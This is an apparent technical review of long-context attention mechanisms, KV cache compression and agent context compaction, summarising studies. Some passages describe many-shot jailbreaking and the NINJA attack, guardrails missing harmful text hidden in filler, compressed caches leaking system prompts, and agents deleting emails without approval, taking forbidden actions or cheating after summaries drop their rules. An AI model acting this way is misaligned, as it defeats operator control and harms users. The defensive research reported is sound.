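The sink can be essential to the computation even if its tokens carry almost no information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Xiao and colleagues dropped the oldest tokens from the KV cache to save memory. Prediction collapsed once the first few tokens were gone, and keeping just four of them restored it. Anyone who edits a model's cache has to take this into account.

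Sinks often occur together with massive activations, a few numbers in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. In the model that Qiu and colleagues measured, the largest activation averaged about 1,053 across layers. They found that these values arise mainly in the feed-forward networks of early layers, and the residual stream then carries them forward. Massive activations cause problems when developers store numbers in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 4-bit format in which 16 numbers may share one scale. A single huge value stretches that scale and leaves the other 15 with very little precision.

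Softmax may not be sufficient to produce a sink. Rizwan and colleagues trained small Transformers, with about a million parameters each, to find a value hidden in a sequence. The first token received 31.6% of attention when the training objective also rewarded correct predictions at every position, but only 4.9% when just the final answer counted. Their conclusion that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink is too strong. Both versions used softmax, so the experiment can't show that the sum-to-one rule is irrelevant. It shows that a sink also needs pressure to produce output at positions with nothing useful to fetch. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) takes the opposite position to Rizwan and colleagues for tasks in which the right response depends on a trigger.

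### Gated attention

Qiu and colleagues changed the architecture and kept the training data the same. They gave each head a way to output almost nothing, wherever its attention weight goes:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's normal output, X is the current token's normalized vector from the residual stream, and W is a trained matrix. The sigmoid function σ turns each entry of XW into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies Y by these numbers entry by entry. When a head's output isn't useful, the gate can scale it to near zero, so the head doesn't have to rely on a sink. The security gates that Shilov and colleagues used against prompt injection work differently, by changing the attention weights on labeled text.

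The researchers tested several versions of the gate in the 15-billion-parameter model, each trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Version | Attention to first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| Gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
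| Gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

The last row strongly supports the explanation, because a gate that can't close leaves the sink almost intact. In the best version, the gates were mostly closed, with an average value of 0.116. The fifth row shows that sinks and massive activations are separate phenomena. A gate on the value vectors removed most of the massive activations, but nearly 30% of attention went to the first token.

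The gate's effect on long texts is harder to interpret. Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, trained them further on sequences of 32,000 tokens, and tested them on RULER, a benchmark of finding and tracking facts in long synthetic texts. At 32,000 tokens, the model with the gate scored 79.8 and the model without it scored 79.5, so the sink apparently did little harm at a length the model had trained on.

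Qiu and colleagues then extended both models to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that adjusts the position encoding without retraining. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. But the adjustment also lowered the ungated model's score at 32,000 tokens, from 79.5 to 37.9. Much of the gated model's advantage may therefore come from tolerating the change in position encoding. They suspect that the ungated model uses its sink to regulate how attention is distributed, and that this pattern adapts badly to the change.

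Developers have since put gates into much larger models, but Rizwan and colleagues point out that the published gate diagnostics stop at 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses gates in some of its layers, accepts a million tokens, but its developers report benchmark scores instead of sink measurements. In Rizwan and colleagues' own small models, the gate lowered attention to the first token only from 31.6% to 26.1%. This result is inconclusive because three ungated runs that differed only in random seed ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates had also barely learned to close after brief training, with an average value of 0.686.

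A.X K2, SK Telecom's 688-billion-parameter model, combines gates with sparse attention and scores 94.6 on RULER at lengths up to 256,000 tokens. This shows that a gated model can work well at twice the length Qiu and colleagues tested. It doesn't isolate the gate's contribution, because SK Telecom also trained the model directly on sequences of 128,000 tokens.

In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) studied the gate in a one-billion-parameter model. A strong sink leaves a common pattern in the outputs for many tokens because those tokens all take in the same value vector. The gate weakened patterns aligned with the sink more than others, leaving them with 74% of their standardized variance, compared with 94.5% for weakly aligned patterns. This difference nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced each gate with its average over the vector's entries, so the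 gate does more than scale down the whole output. They tested passages of only 512 tokens, so the results don't show whether the same happens in long contexts.

### Rotary position encoding

Dilution depends on how many tokens compete for attention, but a head's scores also depend on where those tokens are. Many current models encode position by rotation. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query is at position m, the key is at position n, and the pair turns by θ for each token, the score depends on the angle

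(m − n)θ

The absolute positions cancel out, leaving only the distance between them. For example, if both pairs are (1, 0) before rotation, they contribute cos((m − n)θ) to the score.

Rotary position embeddings rotate different pairs of query and key dimensions at different speeds. With a common setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly 0.0001. In a model trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the slowest pair never turns by more than about 47 degrees. At 16,384 tokens it reaches 94 degrees, and its cosine, which never fell below 0.68 in training, becomes slightly negative. The network has not learned to use attention scores that include such values.

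Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, separated this problem from dilution. They trained models with 345 million parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens (8K) on the same data, which included retrieval tasks like those in the tests. One model used RoPE, and another used HoPE, which keeps the fast rotations but leaves the slow pairs unrotated so that longer texts don't produce unfamiliar angles.

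They also applied a correction to each model without retraining it. For the RoPE model they used YaRN, which slows some of the rotations to bring large distances back into the familiar range and also sharpens attention. For the HoPE model they only sharpened attention. They multiplied each query beyond position 8,192 by

1 + 0.1 ln(position / 8,192)

At 65,536 tokens, this factor is 1.21. It widens a gap of 10 between the right token's score and the other tokens' scores to 12.1, which is just enough to offset having eight times as many other tokens. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each model found a single planted fact.

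| Model | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 100 | 99 | 92 | 74 | 44 |
| HoPE | 100 | 99 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| HoPE with sharpening | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

The plain RoPE model failed completely at twice its training length. The HoPE model still worked at that length but failed by 64K, where its attention had become much more spread out. Sharpening the attention was enough to fix this failure. Because sharpening changed none of the weights, the model must already have been able to recognize the right token, but its attention was too diffuse to use what it recognized.

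Sharpening helped much less with the harder task of following a chain of variable assignments. The HoPE model solved 54% of these problems at 8K and, with sharpening, at most 21% at greater lengths. Keeping attention concentrated isn't always enough for simple retrieval either. Hu and colleagues tested a form of sparse attention that reads only selected blocks of text. Its attention was almost as concentrated at 64K as at 8K, but it ranked a block containing the required evidence first in at most 10% of cases.

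### Position bias

Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models answered questions best when the relevant document was near the beginning or end of the input, and worst when it was in the middle. The graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped.

Current models do much better on this kind of test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed one relevant document among 20 and compared accuracy at five positions in four languages. The difference between the best and worst position averaged 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 points for GPT-5.2. They also found that models that reason at length before answering are nearly unaffected by position, likely because a fact the model has copied into its chain of thought is close to the answer.

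However, 20 documents fill only a small part of a modern context window, and a question at the end identifies the information the model needs. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead moved the task itself. They tested nine models on 50 school mathematics problems per condition, with each problem placed either at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of filler.

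When the filler around a problem was other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end of a 64,000-token input and 8% of those in the middle. Three of four newer models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) scored within 6 points as well in the middle as at the end, and the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 32 points lower in the middle. But when the filler was unanswered problems, all four newer models did worse in the middle than at the end, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and input length.

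The errors suggest interference from similar text. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle condition matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% in the end condition. Unanswered filler may also make it hard to tell which problem is the task. If so, the result has as much to do with recognizing the instruction as with finding it, though a failure at either can leave the user's problem unsolved.

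At 8,000 tokens, repeating the task at the end of the input brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal accuracy. Repeating it in the middle was less reliable, raising Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% but leaving Qwen 2.5-7B at 4%. Repeating an important instruction at the end is therefore a sensible precaution, though at 64,000 tokens it still left two of the four older models tested 10 and 12 points below their normal accuracy.

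The U shape is not universal. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth, while Claude-4.5-haiku's accuracy on logical inference dropped to nearly 50% in the middle. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that accuracy on tasks about words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle. Most models restored missing sentences best there, however, which the paper attributes to shallow cues in the surrounding text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which the bias varied by model, length and task and was sometimes marginal in practical document search.

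Attention alone is therefore unlikely to determine the shape of the positional bias. The causal mask makes early tokens visible to every later one, and rotary encoding makes attention scores depend on distance, so the architecture can lead models to treat positions differently. But models that share these features behave very differently, and a newer release can lose most of its predecessor's bias.

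### Instructions and refusals over long inputs

An instruction can change how well a model reads a long text. *Not All Needles Are Found* tested a prompt that told models not to make things up, an instruction developers often use to reduce false answers. With that instruction, ChatGPT-5-mini began to fail systematically on facts in the middle and later parts of texts that filled more than 60% of its context window. The instruction may have made the model too cautious to give answers it could have found, an effect the developer would not have wanted.

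Attackers can use long prompts to weaken a model's refusals. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues filled a prompt with demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then added a real harmful request. The demonstrations draw attention away from the system prompt, as any text of the same length would. This dilution is at most part of the explanation, because the demonstrations also establish a pattern, and the model learned to continue patterns in pretraining.

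*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) mentions another attack, NINJA, which hides the harmful request in a long text. Dilution alone doesn't explain NINJA well either. The attack works only if the model understands the request well enough to answer it, so the long text has to weaken refusal more than it weakens comprehension.

Chen and colleagues tested guardrails, a related safety measure in which a separate model classifies a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. They inserted harmful passages into harmless Wikipedia text and ran 15 guardrail configurations on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. On average, the share of harmful inputs the guardrails caught fell by 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless inputs they correctly passed changed by about 1 point. The share of harmful inputs WildGuard-7B caught fell from 86.4% to 0.1%.

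A second set of inputs contained only the harmful passage, repeated to the required length, to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Detection still fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a fall from 76.0% to 25.1% with harmless filler. Length alone therefore lowered detection by about 18 points, and dilution probably accounts for most of the additional loss with filler.

Measurements inside six of the guardrails support this. As inputs grew 128-fold, attention to the harmful passage when the guardrail made its decision fell by a factor of 3 to 5. That is much less than the toy model suggests, presumably because some heads are good at singling out harmful text. Removing the filler raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, averaged over the inputs in that test, while keeping the same amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24.0%.

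The researchers also directly increased attention to the harmful passage in the 5% of heads most selective for it. Multiplying it by eight raised detection by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. This is causal evidence that attention in those heads affects detection. But the gain is small compared with the total loss in detection, so either many other heads are involved or the decision also fails for other reasons.

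These numbers don't estimate how often chat models stop refusing, because they come from guardrails, which classify text rather than answer it. They do show that safety tests on short prompts are weak evidence about long ones. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because a monitor that misses something tends to report that nothing is wrong.

Long conversations bring similar problems. The system prompt stays at the beginning while each turn adds more text, and if the model breaks a rule once, its own reply becomes an example of breaking it. On one multi-turn agent transcript of 4,096 tokens, *FocuSFT* (2026) found that a model with standard fine-tuning directed only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context, compared with 41.4% under a different fine-tuning method. The transcript was too short for extreme length to explain the low figure, and the difference shows that training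 strongly influences where attention goes. But these figures don't measure whether the model follows its instructions, and a model could attend to a rule and still break it.

### Attention or too little long training data?

The two explanations overlap, because training determines whether a head has as large a gap as softmax requires at a given length. A model that fails at 100,000 tokens may fail both because of dilution and because its developer never trained it on anything that long.

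Correcting a finished model is the best way to identify which part of a failure attention explains. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, sharpening attention raised accuracy at 64K from 1% to 100% without new data or training. The RoPE model's failure at 16K had a different architectural cause, since a model with the same training data but another position encoding did not fail there. Longer training sequences might also have prevented both problems, but they were not necessary to solve either one.

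Other results depend on training. Hu and colleagues also trained a model that had no explicit position encoding and used another form of sparse attention. Training it on short texts from step 10,000 to step 30,000 raised its accuracy at 8K from 82.3% to 88.7% but lowered its accuracy at 128K from 42.0% to 1.0%, with no change to the architecture. Over the same period, a token's absolute position became easier to read from the model's internal vectors, which suggests that the model was learning behavior tied to positions within its 8K window.

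Training on long texts seems to help. In the document search experiment, Gollapudi and colleagues compared their model with MSA-4B, which had much more long-context training. Their model was slightly ahead with 500 documents, but with 10,000, MSA-4B got 16.0% right and theirs got 0.2%. MSA-4B is also about seven times as large and has a different attention design, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone.

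The guardrails' training may also contribute to their failures, since their developers trained them almost entirely on short text. They had little opportunity to learn that one harmful sentence is enough to flag a book-length input. With the same amount of filler, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B lost only 15 points, while WildGuard-7B lost 86. Softmax alone can't explain that difference. The models also differ in size, base model and training, so isolating the effect of training length would require two copies of one guardrail, one trained on short examples and one on long examples.

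An operator who can't retrain the model can still reduce dilution. Chen and colleagues split long inputs into chunks and had the guardrail check each one, which improved average performance across five benchmarks by 22%. Sharpening attention in the selective heads improved it by 13%. Chunking works with any guardrail, including one whose weights the operator can't access, but it may miss a request spread over several chunks, since each chunk can look harmless on its own.

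## Shortening the model's memory of the context

Many systems delete or compress parts of the KV cache, or replace old text with a summary. This can remove an instruction entirely, whereas a diluted instruction is still in the cache.

They do this mainly to save memory. The cache holds a key and a value for every token in every layer, so its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

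*Gated Sparse Attention* (Shen and Shen, 2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 24 layers, 4 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 2 × 24 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 49,152 bytes in the key-value cache. At 128,000 tokens, the cache is about 6.3 gigabytes, nearly twice the size of the model's weights (3.4 gigabytes). Conversations on a server can share the weights, but each needs its own cache.

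### Sharing heads and limiting the window

This model already saves memory by using grouped-query attention. Each layer has 16 query heads, and each group of four shares one set of keys and values. With 16 separate sets, the cache would take up 25 gigabytes. Grouped-query attention keeps every token but gives the heads less variety in what they can look up about it. It's unclear whether this makes the model follow instructions less reliably, because the evidence on lost constraints comes mainly from methods that remove text.

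A sliding window removes more, because a layer with a window of 4,096 tokens stores keys and values only for the latest 4,096 and drops the oldest each time a new one arrives. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the dimensions of OLMo 3 to calculate the memory, in MiB (about a million bytes each), that one layer needs at about 32,000 tokens.

| Type of layer | Memory | Grows with the context |
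|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 32 key-value heads | 512 MiB | Yes |
| Full attention, 8 key-value heads | 128 MiB | Yes |
| Window of 4,096 tokens, 8 key-value heads | 16 MiB | No |
| Recurrent layer (Gated DeltaNet) | 1.05 MiB | No |

A windowed layer has no direct access to a system prompt that is 5,000 tokens back. The prompt's content can still arrive indirectly, because each layer can pass information forward by up to one window. In theory, 12 layers with windows of 32 tokens can reach back 384 tokens. Gelada, Buckman and colleagues trained such a model in *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025) and found that text more than about 100 tokens back did not improve its predictions. A model with the same amount of memory but linear attention, which has a fixed-size state, kept improving over all 1,024 tokens. The theoretical reach of stacked windows is therefore a poor guide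 to how much context a model can use. Production models have much longer windows and usually some layers of full attention, through which they can still read the system prompt.

### Selecting the top-k tokens

Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only part of it for each new token. In the version that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses, a small component called an indexer first gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

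I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

The vectors qⱼ and kₛ are short, so comparing them takes little computation, and the weights wⱼ depend on the current token. The layer then runs ordinary attention over the k tokens with the highest scores, for example 2,048 out of 128,000. If none of the selected tokens belongs to the rule against deleting files, the rule has a weight of exactly zero in that layer for that step. The indexer chooses again at the next token, so it may select the rule later. Because any token may be selected later, the model has to keep the data for all of them, and the method saves computation but hardly any memory. Shen and Shen put the time per generated token at 12% of the standard model's and the memory at 95%.

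They also report that sparse attention did not harm retrieval, with a RULER score of 80.2 at 32,000 tokens against 79.5 for full attention. This apparently matched comparison deserves little weight, because several results for the standard model are identical to figures that Qiu and colleagues had published for models of a different size or with much more training. Independent training runs are very unlikely to agree to the last digit. The block-selecting model that Hu and colleagues tested is better evidence of the risk to retrieval, since it rarely ranked the right block first in long texts.

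### Quantization and eviction

Quantization stores each key and value with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the 6.3-gigabyte cache to about 1.6 gigabytes. Every token stays in the cache, but its keys and values become less precise. There is much less evidence that quantization makes a model lose particular instructions than there is for eviction, which permanently deletes the keys and values of chosen tokens.

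Eviction also changes the influence of the tokens that remain. Suppose a head gives a rule a weight of 0.6 and two other tokens weights of 0.3 and 0.1. If the rule is evicted, softmax rescales the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the head's output is as large as before but comes entirely from the other two tokens. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) criticizes the usual methods for ignoring this distortion. It also proves that eviction is NP-complete, so no efficient exact method is known for choosing what to delete, and practical policies rely on rules of thumb.

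In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five of these policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. StreamingLLM keeps the most recent tokens and the first few, which serve as attention sinks. H2O and TOVA keep tokens that receive a lot of attention, SnapKV counts only attention from the last few tokens, and K-Norm selects tokens by the length of their key vectors.

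The researchers wrote system prompts with two parts: a "defense" that told the model not to reveal its instructions, and a "directive" that gave a requirement for its answers that software could check. They compressed only the system prompt, then either made an ordinary request or asked the model to repeat its instructions. When the defense came first, the models kept following the directive at high compression but increasingly revealed it when asked. At the highest compression, leakage fell because too little of the prompt was left to repeat. When the directive came first, the models instead became worse at following it.

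Most policies deleted far more of the first instruction than of the second. StreamingLLM and SnapKV deleted the most unevenly and also led to the most leakage. But uneven deletion doesn't account for all the leakage. K-Norm removed both instructions at nearly the same rate and still led to a lot of it, probably because it deleted the words that mattered most. The model's weights and the prompt were the same at every level of compression, so training can't explain why a model revealed the secret with a smaller cache but not with a full one.

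A policy may also delete a rule before the rule becomes relevant. *KVzip* (2025) shows that a model using SnapKV answers questions about a passage accurately if it compresses the passage anew for each question, but far less accurately if it reuses the cache compressed for the first question. A rule against deleting files could be lost in a similar way, because it may receive little attention while the user is asking for a summary.

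### Layers with a fixed-size state

Linear attention drops the exponential from the attention formula, which allows a layer to add up the past instead of storing it token by token. In its simplest form, the update rule is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

and the output is Sₜqₜ. The state S is a matrix whose size never changes. Each token adds the product of its value and its key, and a query reads out the values whose keys resemble it. State-space layers such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state forward, with a different update.

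If all keys were at right angles to one another, a query that matched one of them would return exactly the right value. But the number of such keys can't exceed the number of dimensions in a key, which is 96 per head in Olmo Hybrid. With more keys than that, some overlap, and a query for one value also returns part of another. Suppose a rule has the key (1, 0) and the value 5, and a later token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10. The state is then 5 × (1, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (11, 8), and the query (1, 0) for the rule returns 11 instead of 5.

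Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in the table above, clears space before it writes. Merrill and colleagues use the form

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

where αₜ and βₜ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token. The factor αₜ fades the whole state, and the term in parentheses changes what the state already holds in the direction of the new key. With αₜ = 1 and βₜ = 0.5, it erases that content completely. In the example, a query for the later token now returns exactly 10, while a query for the rule returns 9.2, which is closer to 5 but still wrong. Fading adds up too. If αₜ were 0.999 throughout, content from 10,000 tokens ago would retain about 0.005% of its strength. A network can learn to keep αₜ near 1, but then it has to fit more into the same space. The state also has no separate entry for the rule that an engineer could protect.

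Models built entirely from such layers are bad at exact recall over long texts. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, Falcon Mamba 7B scored 68.2 on RULER at 4,000 tokens, 23.8 at 16,000 and 0.0 at 64,000. Developers therefore usually build hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the full-attention layers in these models look up information using queries that the linear layers help build. A hybrid may therefore miss a rule that is intact in its cache if the linear layers help build the wrong query.

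### Hybrids compared with other Transformers

Olmo Hybrid and OLMo 3 provide the closest thing to a matched comparison at a useful size. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters and the same basic design as OLMo 3, but uses Gated DeltaNet in place of the windowed layers, which are three quarters of the total. The models also differ slightly in dimensions and training. The RULER scores below come from base models that both used YaRN to extend the context. IFEval and IFBench measure how well the post-trained models follow checkable instructions.

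| Test | OLMo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| RULER, 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| IFEval, after instruction tuning | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| IFEval, after preference training | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| IFBench, after preference training | 29.3 | 33.3 |

The hybrid was better at long-range recall and about equal at following instructions. Merrill and colleagues emphasize a larger gain of 14.1 points on RULER, but the hybrid used a different method of extending the context for that result. Most of OLMo 3's layers see only a window of the context, so the comparison shows that a recurrent layer can be a better substitute for full attention than a window, but not that it equals full attention. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared an 8-billion-parameter hybrid with a full-attention Transformer trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens,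 and the hybrid scored 2.65 points higher on average across 12 common language tasks. Those tasks don't test whether a model obeys a rule from much earlier in a conversation.

Matched comparisons of safety are lacking, and Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found a similar internal representation of refusal in attention-based, recurrent and hybrid models, although engineers have to read it at a different point in each. This suggests that safety tools can carry over between architectures. It does not show whether hybrids refuse as reliably as attention-based models, because the study used released models from different developers. Recurrent states may also give attackers new openings, and *CLASP* (2026) proposes a defense for hybrids against attacks that poison the hidden state.

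### Summaries in agents

An agent that works for hours can produce more text than its context window holds. The software around the model then typically performs compaction: it has a model summarize the session, removes the old text and continues from the summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the agent sends only the compacted context to the model from then on. The limited window creates the need for compaction, but the summarizing model and its prompt determine what the summary keeps, so the architecture is only an indirect cause of the lost information.

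In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's instruction to wait for approval.

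The researchers then inserted similar constraints into transcripts of about 100,000 tokens. The summarizers and other compactors they tested retained only 17% of the constraints on average. Constraints survived more often near the end of a transcript or in shorter transcripts. In one set of agent sessions, retention was near 90% at 10,000 tokens. This seems to favor compacting early, but that also means compacting more often, and each summary can only preserve what the previous one kept.

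Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured this loss in coding agents. The agents had to rebuild a program, and their prompt prohibited copying the original, submitting work derived from it and using the internet. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the summarization prompt explicitly asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, so some of the increase from the first summary to the tenth may reflect which models compacted most often.

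A developer who looked only at task scores could miss that compaction had removed the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they compacted early or late, because they could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. However, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the experiment doesn't show that losing the rules caused it.

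In 44 recordings of real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of users' constraints, compared with Wang and colleagues' 17%. Part of the difference is that Salle and colleagues also counted descriptions of what to build, and summaries lost only 6% of those. The summaries lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. A summary written to help an agent continue will naturally keep more about the goal than about the limits on how to reach it.

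*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that missing rules cause violations. Seven models never broke a policy while it was in their full context, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of trials. Among the summaries that an independent model judged, the violation rate was 0% when the policy had survived and 38% when it had not. Chen then edited a summary by hand for one model, GLM-5.1, which violated the policy in 60% of trials when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen restored it. An uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens also led to no violations, which rules out length as the explanation in that test.

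GLM-5.1 had seemed unaffected by compaction when it wrote its own summaries. With summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it broke the rules in 53% of trials on organizational policies, such as a spending limit. Overall, compaction raised violations of these policies by 50 percentage points. It raised violations by only 6 points for rules that models often follow without being told, such as protecting secret keys. A safety test that covers only such rules would largely miss the problem.

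Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, varied the content of the summary in simulated office and server tasks. Across five models, agents took a forbidden action in 87% of runs when the summary was written to omit the limits on their authority, and in none when it included them. The test used four tasks that had already produced many violations, so the 87% figure does not estimate how often deployed agents misbehave. It is debatable whether an agent has disobeyed if nothing in its context indicates that it needs approval, but the operator's control has failed either way.

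### Protecting the instructions

Users can repeat a rule in one sentence after compaction. In the inbox experiment, this reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. The remaining failures may have occurred because some summaries had already changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

Wang and colleagues automated the process with a separate 9-billion-parameter model. It reads only the user's messages, collects constraints in a list and appends the list to every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the constraints, and models chose the compliant answer on 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%. Processing 100,000 tokens took 0.03 to 13 seconds, depending on the number of user messages.

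Chen's method, constraint pinning, exempts the rules from compaction and inserts them word for word after each summary. It brought violations back to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model above, those tokens would add 2.3 megabytes to a 6.3-gigabyte cache. Agents with pinned rules completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when they had the full history, so pinning did not make them too cautious. The method requires a rule that software can extract as a quotable sentence. It also shares a weakness with role tags, because a forged policy update in the recent conversation raised violations to 17%. Adding a note that conversation text could not override the pinned rules only lowered this to 10%.

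For cache eviction, Chen and colleagues tried two similar protections at the same overall compression. One keeps chosen words, such as the order not to disclose the prompt, from being deleted. The other, fair eviction, removes the same fraction of every instruction. If the cache has room for 200 of 400 tokens, a 100-token defense keeps 50 and a 300-token directive keeps 150. The researchers scored each method by averaging the gain in instruction-following and the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama 3, fair eviction improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 but H2O by only 0.006, which is within the margin of error. Neither protection slows text generation, but both slightly reduce accuracy on the directive. Someone must also mark the important words for the first method and the boundaries between instructions for the second.

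Blocking actions in software, which also helps against prompt injection, doesn't depend on the model's memory. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, agents with defective summaries committed no violations in 300 runs where the forbidden action was unavailable.

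## How much a fixed number of layers can compute

Even when the cache holds every relevant fact intact, a model has only a fixed number of layers to process those facts before it must produce the next token. How much this matters depends on the task.

Each locker in a row contains a slip with the number of another locker. Locker 3 contains the number 7, locker 7 contains 2, and locker 2 contains 9, so someone who starts at locker 3 and follows the slips three times arrives at locker 9. This work is serial, because each slip must be read to know which locker to open next, and extra people don't make it faster. Checking whether any locker contains the number 9 is parallel, because a hundred people can open a hundred lockers at once. Addition is mostly parallel too. Adding pairs at the same time reduces eight numbers to four sums, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of the seven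 needed to add them one by one.

Some tasks that look serial have a parallel shortcut. Suppose one person stands at every locker, and each asks the person at the next locker in their chain where that person's slip leads. Everyone then knows where two steps lead. After another round they know where four steps lead, and ten rounds cover a chain of 1,024. This method requires work from everyone, including the people whose lockers are not on the route.

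A Transformer layer processes all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it has to wait for the layer before it, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can take in one pass. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that further progress on many problems requires more sequential steps, which parallel computation can't replace. On a companion page, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues acknowledge that this rests on the conjecture that some efficiently solvable problems have no fast parallel solution. Nearly all specialists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

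### The limit for one forward pass

Proofs about Transformers treat the network as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations (gates) connected by wires. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps the computation takes if each gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready.

The standard result covers Transformers with a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision, and vectors that grow at most polynomially with the input length n. Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can reproduce one forward pass of any such network if they can use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are on. The problems these circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves a tighter limit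 for networks that store each number in a constant number of bits. Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can reproduce these networks with only AND, OR and NOT gates, and the problems such circuits can solve form the smaller class AC⁰.

The AC⁰ limit unconditionally rules out some tasks, such as determining whether an arbitrarily long string of bits contains an even number of ones. Most consequences of the TC⁰ limit depend on unproven assumptions. For example, tracking five objects through an arbitrary series of swaps is beyond TC⁰ only if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to log n. That TC⁰ is smaller is another conjecture that most specialists believe.

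Both limits concern inputs that grow without end. They imply that a fixed number of layers fails at some length, but they don't establish whether that length is ten swaps or ten million for a particular 62-layer model.

### Why writing helps

Within the network, information can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but never back down. A result from layer 30 is available to later tokens through the cache at layer 31, but no token can use it in layer 5. A path through the cache therefore passes through each layer at most once, however long the text is.

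This restriction does not apply to a written token, because it enters the network at the first layer. In the locker example, the model can write "7" after one lookup. The next pass starts from that 7 and writes "2" after one more lookup. The same few layers can follow a chain of any length this way, as long as the text fits in the context window.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and constant precision can, by writing T tokens, solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The result assumes that the Transformer's vector dimension can grow in proportion to log n, where n is the input length. Roughly, each token records the output of one gate.

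### Lookups, swaps and counting

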